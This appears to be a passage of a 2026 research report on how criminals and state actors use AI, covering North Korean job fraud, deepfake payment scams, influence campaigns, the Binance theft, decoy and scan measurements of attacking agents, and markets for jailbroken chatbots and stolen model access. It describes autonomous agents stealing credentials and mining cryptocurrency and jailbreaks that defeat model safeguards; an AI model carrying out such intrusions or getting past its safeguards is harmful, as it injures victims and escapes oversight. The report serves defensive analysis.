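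By early 2026, North Korean job applicants were using the LinkedIn accounts of real professionals, often with verified work email addresses, according to The Hacker News' *DPRK Operatives Impersonate Professionals on LinkedIn to Infiltrate Companies* (2026). An employer who looks up such an applicant finds a real person's work history. The Security Alliance, which reported the tactic, recommends that employers test applicants by asking them to connect on LinkedIn, which suggests that the applicants don't always control the accounts.

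### North Korea's remote workers

For years, North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented names. Their pay goes to the government, and some workers also steal data or demand a ransom for it.

AI can help the workers at each stage of the job. Help Net Security reports that Google has seen them use language models to write résumés and to sound authentic in interviews. Once hired, they have to produce working code, which also gives the employer less reason to be suspicious. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of those using Claude seemed unable to program or communicate professionally without it. This is unusually direct evidence that AI can supply a missing skill, although Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from what the workers asked Claude to do.

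The scheme still needs accomplices in the employer's country. A company sends a laptop to its new employee's supposed home, where somebody has to receive it and keep it running while the worker connects from abroad. Christina Chapman kept a "laptop farm" of many such machines at her home in Arizona. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a US court sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

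Nobody has a reliable count of the companies affected. Norway's security service knew of "several cases" in Norway within a year. A panel of UN experts reported in 2024 that the workers earned $250–600 million a year, a wide range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. US authorities seized over $7.7 million in cryptocurrency in June 2025, but the claim that such workers had earned it was then only an allegation.

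These figures don't show how much AI contributed. The scheme Chapman took part in began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so North Korea could place workers in many companies with little or no help from language models.

By August 2026, the workers had moved into healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). Language models may have made it easier for them to seem qualified in an unfamiliar field. They may also have moved because technology companies had become harder to fool after years of warnings.

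### From applicants to recruiters

North Korean groups also pose as employers, and have used fake recruiters to target software developers since at least 2022. In 2026, Google found one group combining this approach with the developers' own AI tools.

A group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and suspects is North Korean attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The photos on its recruiter profiles carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. The watermark is much firmer evidence of AI use than the style of a text or a program.

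The recruiters sent their targets to fake meeting sites and persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script that gave the attackers access. The attackers then changed settings in the company's code repositories so that starting Claude Code would also download a backdoor. They named their access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot, presumably so that anyone who noticed the tokens would assume they belonged to an AI assistant.

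The attackers' only confirmed use of AI was to make portraits, and the published details don't show an agent running the intrusion. Claude Code mattered because the victims used it, and a developer who expects a coding agent to download files and run commands may not notice another download.

A similar campaign targeted developers at almost 100 organisations in April and May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*, the attackers sent more than 250 emails with links to supposed coding assignments, which ran hidden code when developers opened them. One popular editor first prompted users to confirm that they trusted the files, but Cursor, an AI-based editor, did not. The security company Proofpoint describes the number of false projects as industrial in scale, which may point to automation, although one person could easily send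 250 emails in two months. Proofpoint considers a North Korean link likely but not confirmed.

Suspected Chinese spies pose as employers to collect information. NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*, which summarises a CNN investigation, describes consulting firms whose operators used AI and stolen identities to make professional-looking websites. Some recruits wrote research reports without knowing who the client was. The FBI took down 13 of the sites in June, and an analyst at a Washington think tank has found more than 100 others with similar features. China denies the allegations.

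AI makes such a website cheaper to build, but an operator doesn't need many of them. In 2018, a Singaporean named Dickson Yeo advertised jobs at a single fake company. According to the US Justice Department, 90% of the résumés he received came from US military and government employees with security clearances. He later pleaded guilty to acting as a foreign agent.

### Faces and voices on calls

One of the best-documented deepfake payment frauds took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from existing footage, so the employee was probably watching a recording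 rather than live deepfakes.

In a similar case in March 2025, a finance director in Singapore transferred about $499,000 after a deepfake video call. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, and the police recovered the first payment.

Confirmed cases like these are probably a small part of the total, because companies that lose money this way may prefer not to publicise it. Vendors' figures suggest rapid growth but are harder to interpret. CrowdStrike reported that voice phishing, in which a caller talks the victim into giving up access or money, grew by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. That figure doesn't measure the money lost or how many callers used AI. A caller pretending to be from the IT help desk doesn't need a cloned voice if the employee has never spoken to the help desk.

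There is better evidence that people use live deepfakes in job interviews. In August 2025, Binance's security chief, Jimmy Su, described applicants who used voice changers and deepfake video, according to ITC.ua's *Північнокорейські хакери щоденно намагаються влаштуватися на роботу в Binance*. Slow responses sometimes gave them away, because their software was translating and changing their voices at the same time. Some failed when the interviewer asked them to cover their face with a hand, which broke the deepfake.

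Su could only describe applicants whom Binance had caught, so his account is weak evidence of how often the method works. The hand test may also become less useful as the software improves, and similar challenges had mixed results in the laboratory.

The attackers Amazon described were trying to get a live deepfake past an exchange's identity check. An operator who succeeds gains an account that may be useful for moving money stolen elsewhere. The victims of the theft would have no way of knowing that a deepfake was involved.

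### Platforms for running personas

In August 2026, Google investigated a platform built to automate whole influence campaigns on regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. It instructed language models to copy local dialects and slang and to add deliberate typing errors. It also gave its images grain and uneven lighting so they would pass for smartphone photos.

These details show that the developers were thinking about detection, but not that they avoided it.

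The contractor with plans for more than 100,000 accounts intended to run them on cloud phone farms, which are large sets of phones that an operator controls remotely. Platforms tend to distrust a new account that immediately posts about politics, so the contractor's software first "aged" each account by having language models imitate ordinary scrolling and browsing. The account would start pushing campaign messages only after this period. The contractor planned to sell the system to its own government and to foreign clients.

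With such a system, one operator could prepare thousands of accounts at once without employing people to manage them. This is the closest known match to the infrastructure Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expected persona swarms to use. However, the contractor was still building the platform, and the figure of 100,000 is its intended capacity. Help Net Security reports no audience for this system or for the one Google investigated in August.

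In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attempts to use Google's model for influence operations had produced no breakthrough, and that it hadn't found the generated content in circulation. By November it had high confidence that influence operators were using language models routinely. These findings are compatible, because operators can use language models routinely without making their propaganda more persuasive.

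The May report did find suspected AI content in circulation from another source, a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload. The campaign had combined real video of journalists with fabricated audio that closely matched their voices. It had borrowed news organisations' branding long before this, so voice cloning improved an existing method of impersonation.

### Operations that reached an audience

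In October 2026, OpenAI disrupted two campaigns, which its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Dark Clark (Russian) and Bogus Bylines (Iranian). Both got further than most campaigns, and neither relied on a swarm.

Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona, but the centre had real local employees who interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI thinks these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was the employees' original work. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce forged documents and scripts for fake audio recordings.

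But they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Some of these reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States or other Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen real news sites published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One of those sites had a potential audience of almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

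The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which did much worse. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the comments typically got single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators calculated their results misleadingly, perhaps to impress whoever was paying them.

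OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Few of the campaigns it tracks get above 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Iranian campaign reached 4 because it got into established media, and the Russian one reached 5 because politicians in several countries seem to have commented on its claims.

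The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many people believe it. In May, for instance, a fake recording claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it, which is good evidence that the story had spread, but the denial may also have persuaded people that the story was false.

The operators may also have taken credit for incidents they didn't cause. They had asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could claim to have caused, and OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in their internal reports. Propagandists have long exaggerated their success to their employers, and language models make this easier.

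In August 2026, OpenAI also exposed a Russian campaign built around a false institute in Israel, with copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the campaign's construction as elaborate but its audiences as relatively small. A convincing front therefore isn't enough to attract a large audience. In the two October campaigns, editors or local staff passed the material on in good faith, which probably helped those campaigns more than generated text did.

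OpenAI remarked that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. The two cases provide little support for the persona-swarm scenario. Almost nobody noticed the Iranian campaign's mass commenting, which was the part that came closest to a swarm.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance has published an initial account of the theft, so we can examine which steps needed AI.

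The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets looked for an AI coding tool online and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of their colleagues, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

In September, a false recruiter approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. Mediafax's *Binance explică cum s-a produs atacul cibernetic „extrem de sofisticat”* quotes Binance as saying that the interviewer showed the engineer a social media account with personal photos and videos during a live video interview. In another interview, the supposed chief executive of an invented company told the engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malware onto a work computer. Press accounts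 of the report don't mention deepfakes, so the interviewers may have been people using false names.

On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script that moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. Other thefts continued for nearly four hours because the attackers had set up permissions on the blockchain that kept working after Binance suspended withdrawals.

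Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element of the attack. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he points out that the false recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and engineers' excessive permissions didn't require a language model.

This fits the published facts, but Binance hasn't explained which function of the tool the attackers abused, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* goes further and refers to a flaw in the tool. If the attackers asked the tool to find a route to the wallets, an AI agent did part of the intrusion. If they only used its access to other computers, an ordinary administration program with the same access would have worked just as well. Binance has promised an independent review,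 which may show which happened.

The attackers could also have used AI in ways that Binance couldn't see, for example to write the malware or prepare for the interviews. Segal argues that they didn't need AI, which doesn't rule out that they used it.

Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, blames AI more directly. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, he argues that AI tools now find flaws in code far more thoroughly than people can, and that this puts every bank and exchange at risk. The theft as Binance describes it depended mainly on deceiving engineers and misusing their access, though Zhao may be right about the general risk. He is a Binance shareholder, so it suits him better to blame a danger to the whole industry than the permissions Binance gave its own staff.

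The case also shows that a patient attacker can gain a lot without attacking many targets. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion, almost six years of the remote workers' earnings even at the highest UN estimate. Binance also blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. The theft brought in about $60 million per attempt when averaged over all 58. The attempts surely differed in effort, and some may have come from other groups. But with returns that large, paying people to conduct a few careful interviews is cheap, and replacing them with agents that make more mistakes might not save enough money to be worthwhile.

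### Where people remain

The grades below refer to the attacker's use of AI. Producing a photo or changing a voice counts as advice, the lowest grade.

| Operation | What people did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean remote workers | Attended interviews, delivered the work and looked after laptops | Mostly advice |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Not fully known, with no sign of an agent running the intrusion | Probably advice |
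| Arup fraud | Prepared the false call and collected the money | Advice |
| Dark Clark | Managed staff, chose the stories and ordered the forgeries | Advice |
| Bogus Bylines | Chose the topics and dealt with editors | Advice |
| Contractor's account platform | Would choose the campaign and its messages | Unattended stage, if it works as planned |
| Binance theft | Probably conducted the interviews and directed the intrusion | Unclear for the internal AI tool, otherwise no confirmed use |

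These operations are much less autonomous than the intrusions through ARTEX or PaperCut. One likely reason is that mistakes are harder to recover from. An agent that fails to break into a server can try again a second later, but a recruiter who says something odd in an interview may lose a target who took weeks to find. Some of the work is also physical, such as receiving a laptop.

But the difference may be smaller than the evidence suggests. Someone who runs hundreds of personas on an open-weight model doesn't appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. A good persona is also harder to recognise than an intrusion, because victims who never become suspicious don't report it.

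## Measurements from decoys, internet scans and banned accounts

Many intrusions also go unreported because the victim never notices them. Investigators found several of the known cases only because an operator had left a server open to the internet. The nine intrusions compared earlier could be a large share of all intrusions by agents, or one in a thousand, and reading the case reports more closely wouldn't reveal which.

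To find out how common such attacks are, somebody has to count them in a consistent way. Security and AI companies do this with decoys, internet scans and records of banned accounts, but each count depends on what the company can recognise:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share that somebody detects and recognises

A company's count of attacks can double because attacks doubled or because the company became twice as good at recognising them. Better recognition is a serious possibility in 2026, when companies were still learning what an attack by an agent looks like. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that proving an attacker used AI is "operationally difficult". Sophos calls one of its cases unusual because the attacker had left the development framework on a device.

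### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see more than most companies because it can read what attackers ask Claude to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against the MITRE ATT&CK list of attack techniques, and the matching produced 13,873 observations.

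Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such components, so an attack with no chance of success scores zero. Anthropic summed them so that it would also notice, for example, a malicious user who had built working malware but had no known victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a high score isn't evidence of a successful attack.

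The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

The attackers' behaviour changed much less than their scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Account discovery, which usually means listing the users of a system the attacker has already entered, became 8.9% more common, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. Small changes like these could have moved many accounts across the line between low and medium risk if their scores were already close to it.

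The study also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing. A sample selected for its level of detail can't establish this, because its size depends on how many accounts Anthropic investigated thoroughly. Some people may also have held several accounts.

The findings on attack stages are more useful. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. An agent that runs a whole intrusion usually has to do this. So most of these attackers seem to have used Claude to prepare attacks rather than run them inside networks, even though 80% had access to an agent, Claude Code.

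The 6.5% may be too low for attackers in general. Anthropic can't see anyone who runs an open-weight model, and attackers who expected Claude to refuse the later stages may have used another model for those stages. The study also ended four months before the release of ARTEX.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but they gave it one of the highest weights in the risk score, which explains part of the difference.

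Guru and colleagues avoided this problem for technical skill by taking it out of the score before comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that the attackers who got the most help from AI weren't necessarily the more skilled ones.

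*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research arm Talos, reaches a different conclusion, which is that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI lets them achieve. It draws on records of conversations with AI models that attackers had left on computers. One novice got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. But the novice needed the model for every repair, and the model increasingly objected. Another operator, who understood bulk email but not programming, had a model build a mailing system. The system failed to sign its messages correctly throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began limiting them.

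The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's score mostly measures how worrying an attacker's activity was, and a novice can ask for something as worrying as an expert can. Talos examined whether the results worked. Its logs come from people who carelessly left them behind, so they can't show how common each type of attacker is, but they are better evidence of success than Anthropic's score. In Murray and colleagues' formula, AI may be raising N, the number of people who attempt attacks, more than P, a novice's chance of succeeding.

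### Attacks on decoys

Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate commonly attacked systems. It recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Computertrends (2026). Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts against all other technologies MadPot monitors rose by only about 80%.

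The ninefold rise is in attacks on AI software, not attacks by AI. Ordinary scripts could have made nearly all of these attempts, and one operator can make millions of them. AI servers are attractive targets because they often store cloud passwords and have computing power that an intruder can use for free.

There was also more AI software to attack. The scanning company Censys found it at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). This 63% increase is far too small to explain a ninefold rise by itself. New flaws probably explain more, since almost half of the AI exploits that Amazon recorded in 2026 targeted flaws disclosed that year. Each disclosure gives attackers another flaw to try and Amazon another kind of attempt to recognise.

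The count would also rise if Amazon added decoys. A general expansion of the network is unlikely to explain the increase, because the count rose much less for other technologies, but Amazon could have added decoys that imitate AI software in particular. The median time before a new decoy receives its first AI exploit depends less on the number of decoys. It fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, which is better evidence than the count that attackers are searching harder for AI software.

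Amazon has much less evidence about agents, and it comes from a few incidents. In one, a decoy imitated a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which gives AI models a standard way to use outside tools. The visitor read a list of tools that had no public documentation and, within 348 milliseconds, used the right one to take planted cloud credentials. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of removing fake data, changing its method after each failure.

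Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. A fixed script could have worked as fast but couldn't have used tools its author had never seen. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy.

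Moderate confidence seems right. The pauses and changes of method are good evidence that a model was involved. The 348 milliseconds are weaker evidence, because language models often take longer to begin a reply. A script that searched the list for words like "credentials" might also have found the right tool. The visitor may have combined a model with prepared scripts. The decoy couldn't record whether a person had chosen the target or was watching.

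Decoys that imitate AI services can capture an agent's instructions and memory, because an attacker looking for free computing power may send the agent's requests through them. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents this way, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The records named hundreds of targets, though the agents may not have breached all of them. They also showed that people had told the agents which countries to work through and to leave mainland China alone. Clubic (2026) reports that a team of agents on another decoy guessed passwords, discussed cryptocurrency scams and shared their findings in a chat channel.

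The security company Symantec captured an agent's full instructions with a similar decoy in the summer of 2026. The agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Its instructions covered finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

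Mining matters here because it earns money without a buyer or a negotiation. If the agent worked as designed, it could go from choosing a target to making money without a person, which would make this an unattended operation. But Symantec's decoy didn't run the attacker's tools, so the capture is evidence of the operator's plans, not of success. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that figure covers all outside requests, not just those from agents.

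A smaller study suggests that few visitors to a decoy are attackers. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with an unprotected MCP decoy between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 could use its protocol and 24 attacked it. Visitors' tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. With only 24 attackers, one or two very active ones could account for most of that rise.

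Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, built a decoy to detect AI agents. According to the security company Dropzone AI, the decoy recorded more than 12.4 million interactions between October 2024 and August 2025, and only a small subset showed signs of AI. This is one of the few counts that cover both agents and other traffic, but it ended before any of the intrusions compared earlier took place.

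Decoy networks are unlikely to record attackers who choose their victims carefully. Vapor Panda's operator, for example, had no reason to touch a decoy when using old stolen keys.

### Installations of attack frameworks

Internet scans find a lot of attack software, but they count installations, and an installation may never have attacked anyone.

| Company | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
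| Censys | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Live ARTEX consoles open to the public | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Systems that hosted ARTEX then or earlier | 2,557 |
| Arete | Addresses that may host ARTEX | About 4,100 |
| Infrawatch | Hosts running any attack framework of this kind | 8,105 |

The ARTEX counts differ partly because the companies used different definitions. IT-Online gives two figures from Check Point, and the higher one includes systems that no longer ran the program. The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 is closer to Check Point's 1,608 than to Censys's 1,465, although The Record credited Censys. Censys may have updated its count, or The Record may have named the wrong company.

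All of these counts miss some installations. An ARTEX console doesn't have to be open to the internet, so Censys thinks the true total is "likely higher", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). A scan that looks for the original may also miss renamed versions. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes one such version, which attackers used to search for passwords and explore victims' Amazon cloud accounts.

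The counts also include authorised testers and people who installed the software out of curiosity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 155 of the 1,465 ARTEX hosts Censys found also ran other software that Censys classifies as a threat. These hosts are more suspicious than the rest, but 155 is not a reliable minimum for the number of attackers, because the threat category includes ScopeSentry, a scanning tool by ARTEX's author, and some other tools that authorised testers also use.

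One operator can also run several hosts. An operator Check Point described used two consoles, and the roughly 650 identically configured hosts that Censys found may belong to very few people. Infrawatch's total of 8,105 hosts covers several frameworks, including ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, and Infosecurity Magazine reports 10,848 separate services on those hosts.

Better detection can't explain all of the growth, because ARTEX didn't exist before late July. Another framework, CyberStrikeAI, also appears to have spread. The security company Team Cymru saw it at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026, according to NopalCyber. By November, Censys had found it on 70 of the ARTEX hosts alone. The companies may have searched differently, but a real increase seems likely.

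### Attacks by agents, zero-days and national incidents

CrowdStrike has published figures that are closer to a count of the attacks themselves. According to The Vanguard USA, it observed roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October with a few days of the month left.

CrowdStrike was also learning to recognise these attacks during those two months, and it published its first findings about ARTEX on 7 October. If it recognised 10% of agent attacks in September and 28% in October, it would have recorded almost exactly this rise even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

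It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. It told reporters that Vapor Panda alone had compromised about 140 organisations in October, but the company counted only 126 attacks in total that month, so it can't have counted each organisation as a separate attack. It may have counted each campaign once or included only attacks on its own customers.

A real rise is still the more likely explanation. In the summer, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 described AI attacks as rare and mostly not very successful, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. The UK's NCSC, which has no security product to sell, later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

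Google's count of zero-days is weaker evidence because it includes exploits that people developed without AI. TechRadar reports at least eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so August accounts for more than half of the increase.

Better detection could also account for some of it. Investigators can count a zero-day only after somebody notices it, and people were finding far more flaws of every kind. Eric Brandwine of Amazon's cloud business told Computertrends that the public catalogue of software flaws grew by about 18,000 in all of 2020 and by about that many each month in 2026. As more people and models search for flaws, they are more likely to find one that attackers were already using.

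Counts of published exploits have become almost meaningless. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches. Hundreds of exploits that didn't work then appeared, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. They did no direct harm to websites, but defenders had to spend time checking them.

The NCSC's yearly count of nationally significant incidents, by contrast, fell from 204 to 80, and their share of all cases where the agency supported victims fell from 48% to 24%. Better detection would normally raise this count, but catching intruders earlier could stop some incidents from becoming serious.

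The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and they are unlikely to include a small firm that loses its customer database. They are evidence against a large AI-driven increase in serious attacks on Britain before September 2026, but ARTEX was available for only about five weeks of the year they cover.

### How many operators, and how much autonomy

By late 2026, at least dozens of independent operators were probably using agents for attacks, and there may well have been hundreds. About 666 of the accounts in Anthropic's study had misused Claude Code. Even if each person had five accounts on average (an invented figure), that would be more than 130 people, although many of them used the agent only to write malware. Censys found about 815 distinct ARTEX deployments. If one in ten belonged to a different attacker, there would be about 80 attackers, not counting any hidden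 consoles. Thousands of operators are possible, but the scans don't establish that.

The share of attacks that agents carry out is much less certain. To calculate it, a company would have to count agent attacks and all other attacks in the same way. CrowdStrike's monthly figures cover only agent attacks, while Amazon's 6.2 million attempts include an unknown number by agents. Palisade's decoy recorded both kinds of attack, but its results were more than a year old when ARTEX spread. Anthropic's 6.5% is the share of selected accounts that used Claude for one stage of an attack, so it doesn't measure agents' share of attacks.

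The share that runs without human help is even harder to estimate. CrowdStrike's "agentic" attacks presumably include Vapor Panda's, in which a person gave orders throughout. Amazon could infer autonomy from the timing of 94 actions on one decoy, but to estimate a percentage it would need similar detail for a large sample of visitors.

The evidence for growth in the autumn is stronger, because CrowdStrike's count, the NCSC's warning and the spread of ARTEX installations all point to it. These sources aren't fully independent, since the search for ARTEX was widespread by October. Using the same decoys and the same rules for recognising agents every month would make it much easier to tell how much of the rise came from attackers and how much from better detection.

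## What underground markets sell

An operator may be able to buy some of what an attack needs, such as access to a model, a batch of verified accounts or an hour of a stranger's time. If these are cheap and reliable, more people can become attackers, so the markets provide some evidence about N, the number of actors in Murray and colleagues' formula.

### Why an advert is not a sale

Most research on these markets starts with what buyers and sellers write. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used the archive to collect 97,895 threads that mentioned AI or related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely.

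Other researchers record advertised prices, buy products to see whether they work, or plant decoy credentials and watch what thieves do with them. Records that police seize from a seller would be better evidence of sales because they can show who paid and how often, but researchers studying AI services have mostly not had such records.

An advert is evidence only that somebody wants to sell something. The seller may have no customers, may post the same offer under several names, or may plan to keep the money and deliver nothing.

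### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers began advertising chatbots for criminals under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine marketplaces and forums and found 14 of these services. Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month.

The team then tried to obtain them and got nine, two as free samples. Three sellers, including those behind WormGPT and FraudGPT, took the team's payment and never gave access. Another became suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to sell.

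Most of the products that did arrive were wrappers around ordinary models. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two others ran on older OpenAI models. Some sellers had added a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Others used models that had no safeguards to begin with. A few of the wrappers still produced working malicious code that virus scanners missed, but a buyer could have got much the same from the underlying model.

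WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, according to Lin and colleagues. At its advertised price of €109 a month, that would be roughly 240 monthly subscriptions. Some customers complained that they received nothing, so the income is better evidence that people wanted such a tool than that they used one.

Forum users soon became sceptical too. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these chatbots and much speculation about them, but no significant evidence that novices had used them to make working tools. People who said they had built one well-known product admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. That became harder, and by late 2024 a new jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week.

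### How LLMjacking works

Stolen access to the best models is now more valuable than a special chatbot. The theft usually begins with a key or cloud password that a developer accidentally published, or with an AI service that a company left open to the internet. Some malware now also searches developers' computers for the settings files of coding assistants, which often contain unprotected keys, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

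Next, the thief checks that the key works. Google found one group doing this with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a similar check on a small independent network of decoys, where one operator stole 53 planted credentials over six days and tried them on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model within ten seconds of each theft. The operator was running a single script, so this part of the trade doesn't need an agent.

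The thief may then try to get wider permissions inside the victim's cloud account. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had AI services switched off and the intruder switched them on. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intruder who used language models to go from a leaked key to full administrative control in under ten minutes, then began using the victim's models. The intruder also tried to enter accounts that didn't exist, which Sysdig's researchers took as a sign that a model had made up the accounts.

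Finally, the thief uses the access or sells it. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut the intruders off. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is just under $2 a call, so the requests were probably long and sent to expensive models.

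These bills come from companies that called in Mandiant, and those companies probably lost more than most victims. The bills also don't measure what the thieves earned, because thieves resell access for much less than the victim pays for it.

### LLM Mixers

Google calls the resale storefronts LLM Mixers. A mixer pools stolen keys from many victims and sends each customer's requests through whichever keys still work. Help Net Security reports that mixers charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Google also found the work divided between one group that broke into companies and another that ran the storefront.

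Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a mixer that offered unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google believes the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone wouldn't prove this, since the seller could be passing off a cheaper model as a better one, but Google also identified an attacker who supplied the service with stolen keys. The service also announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the theft and cancelled their keys.

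In September 2026, Google reported a large increase in both buyers and sellers of AI accounts on the forums it watches. SecurityBrief US adds that average prices had more than doubled that year. Demand may have grown faster than supply, but the average would also rise if sellers had started offering more expensive accounts. Discounts remained large. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, mentions access at up to 97% off and some sellers who promised a free replacement if the provider blocked the account.

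Some of these offers are fraudulent. Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026 and found a notable increase in scams, many involving fake resale of access to Claude. A count of adverts therefore overstates how much access is really for sale.

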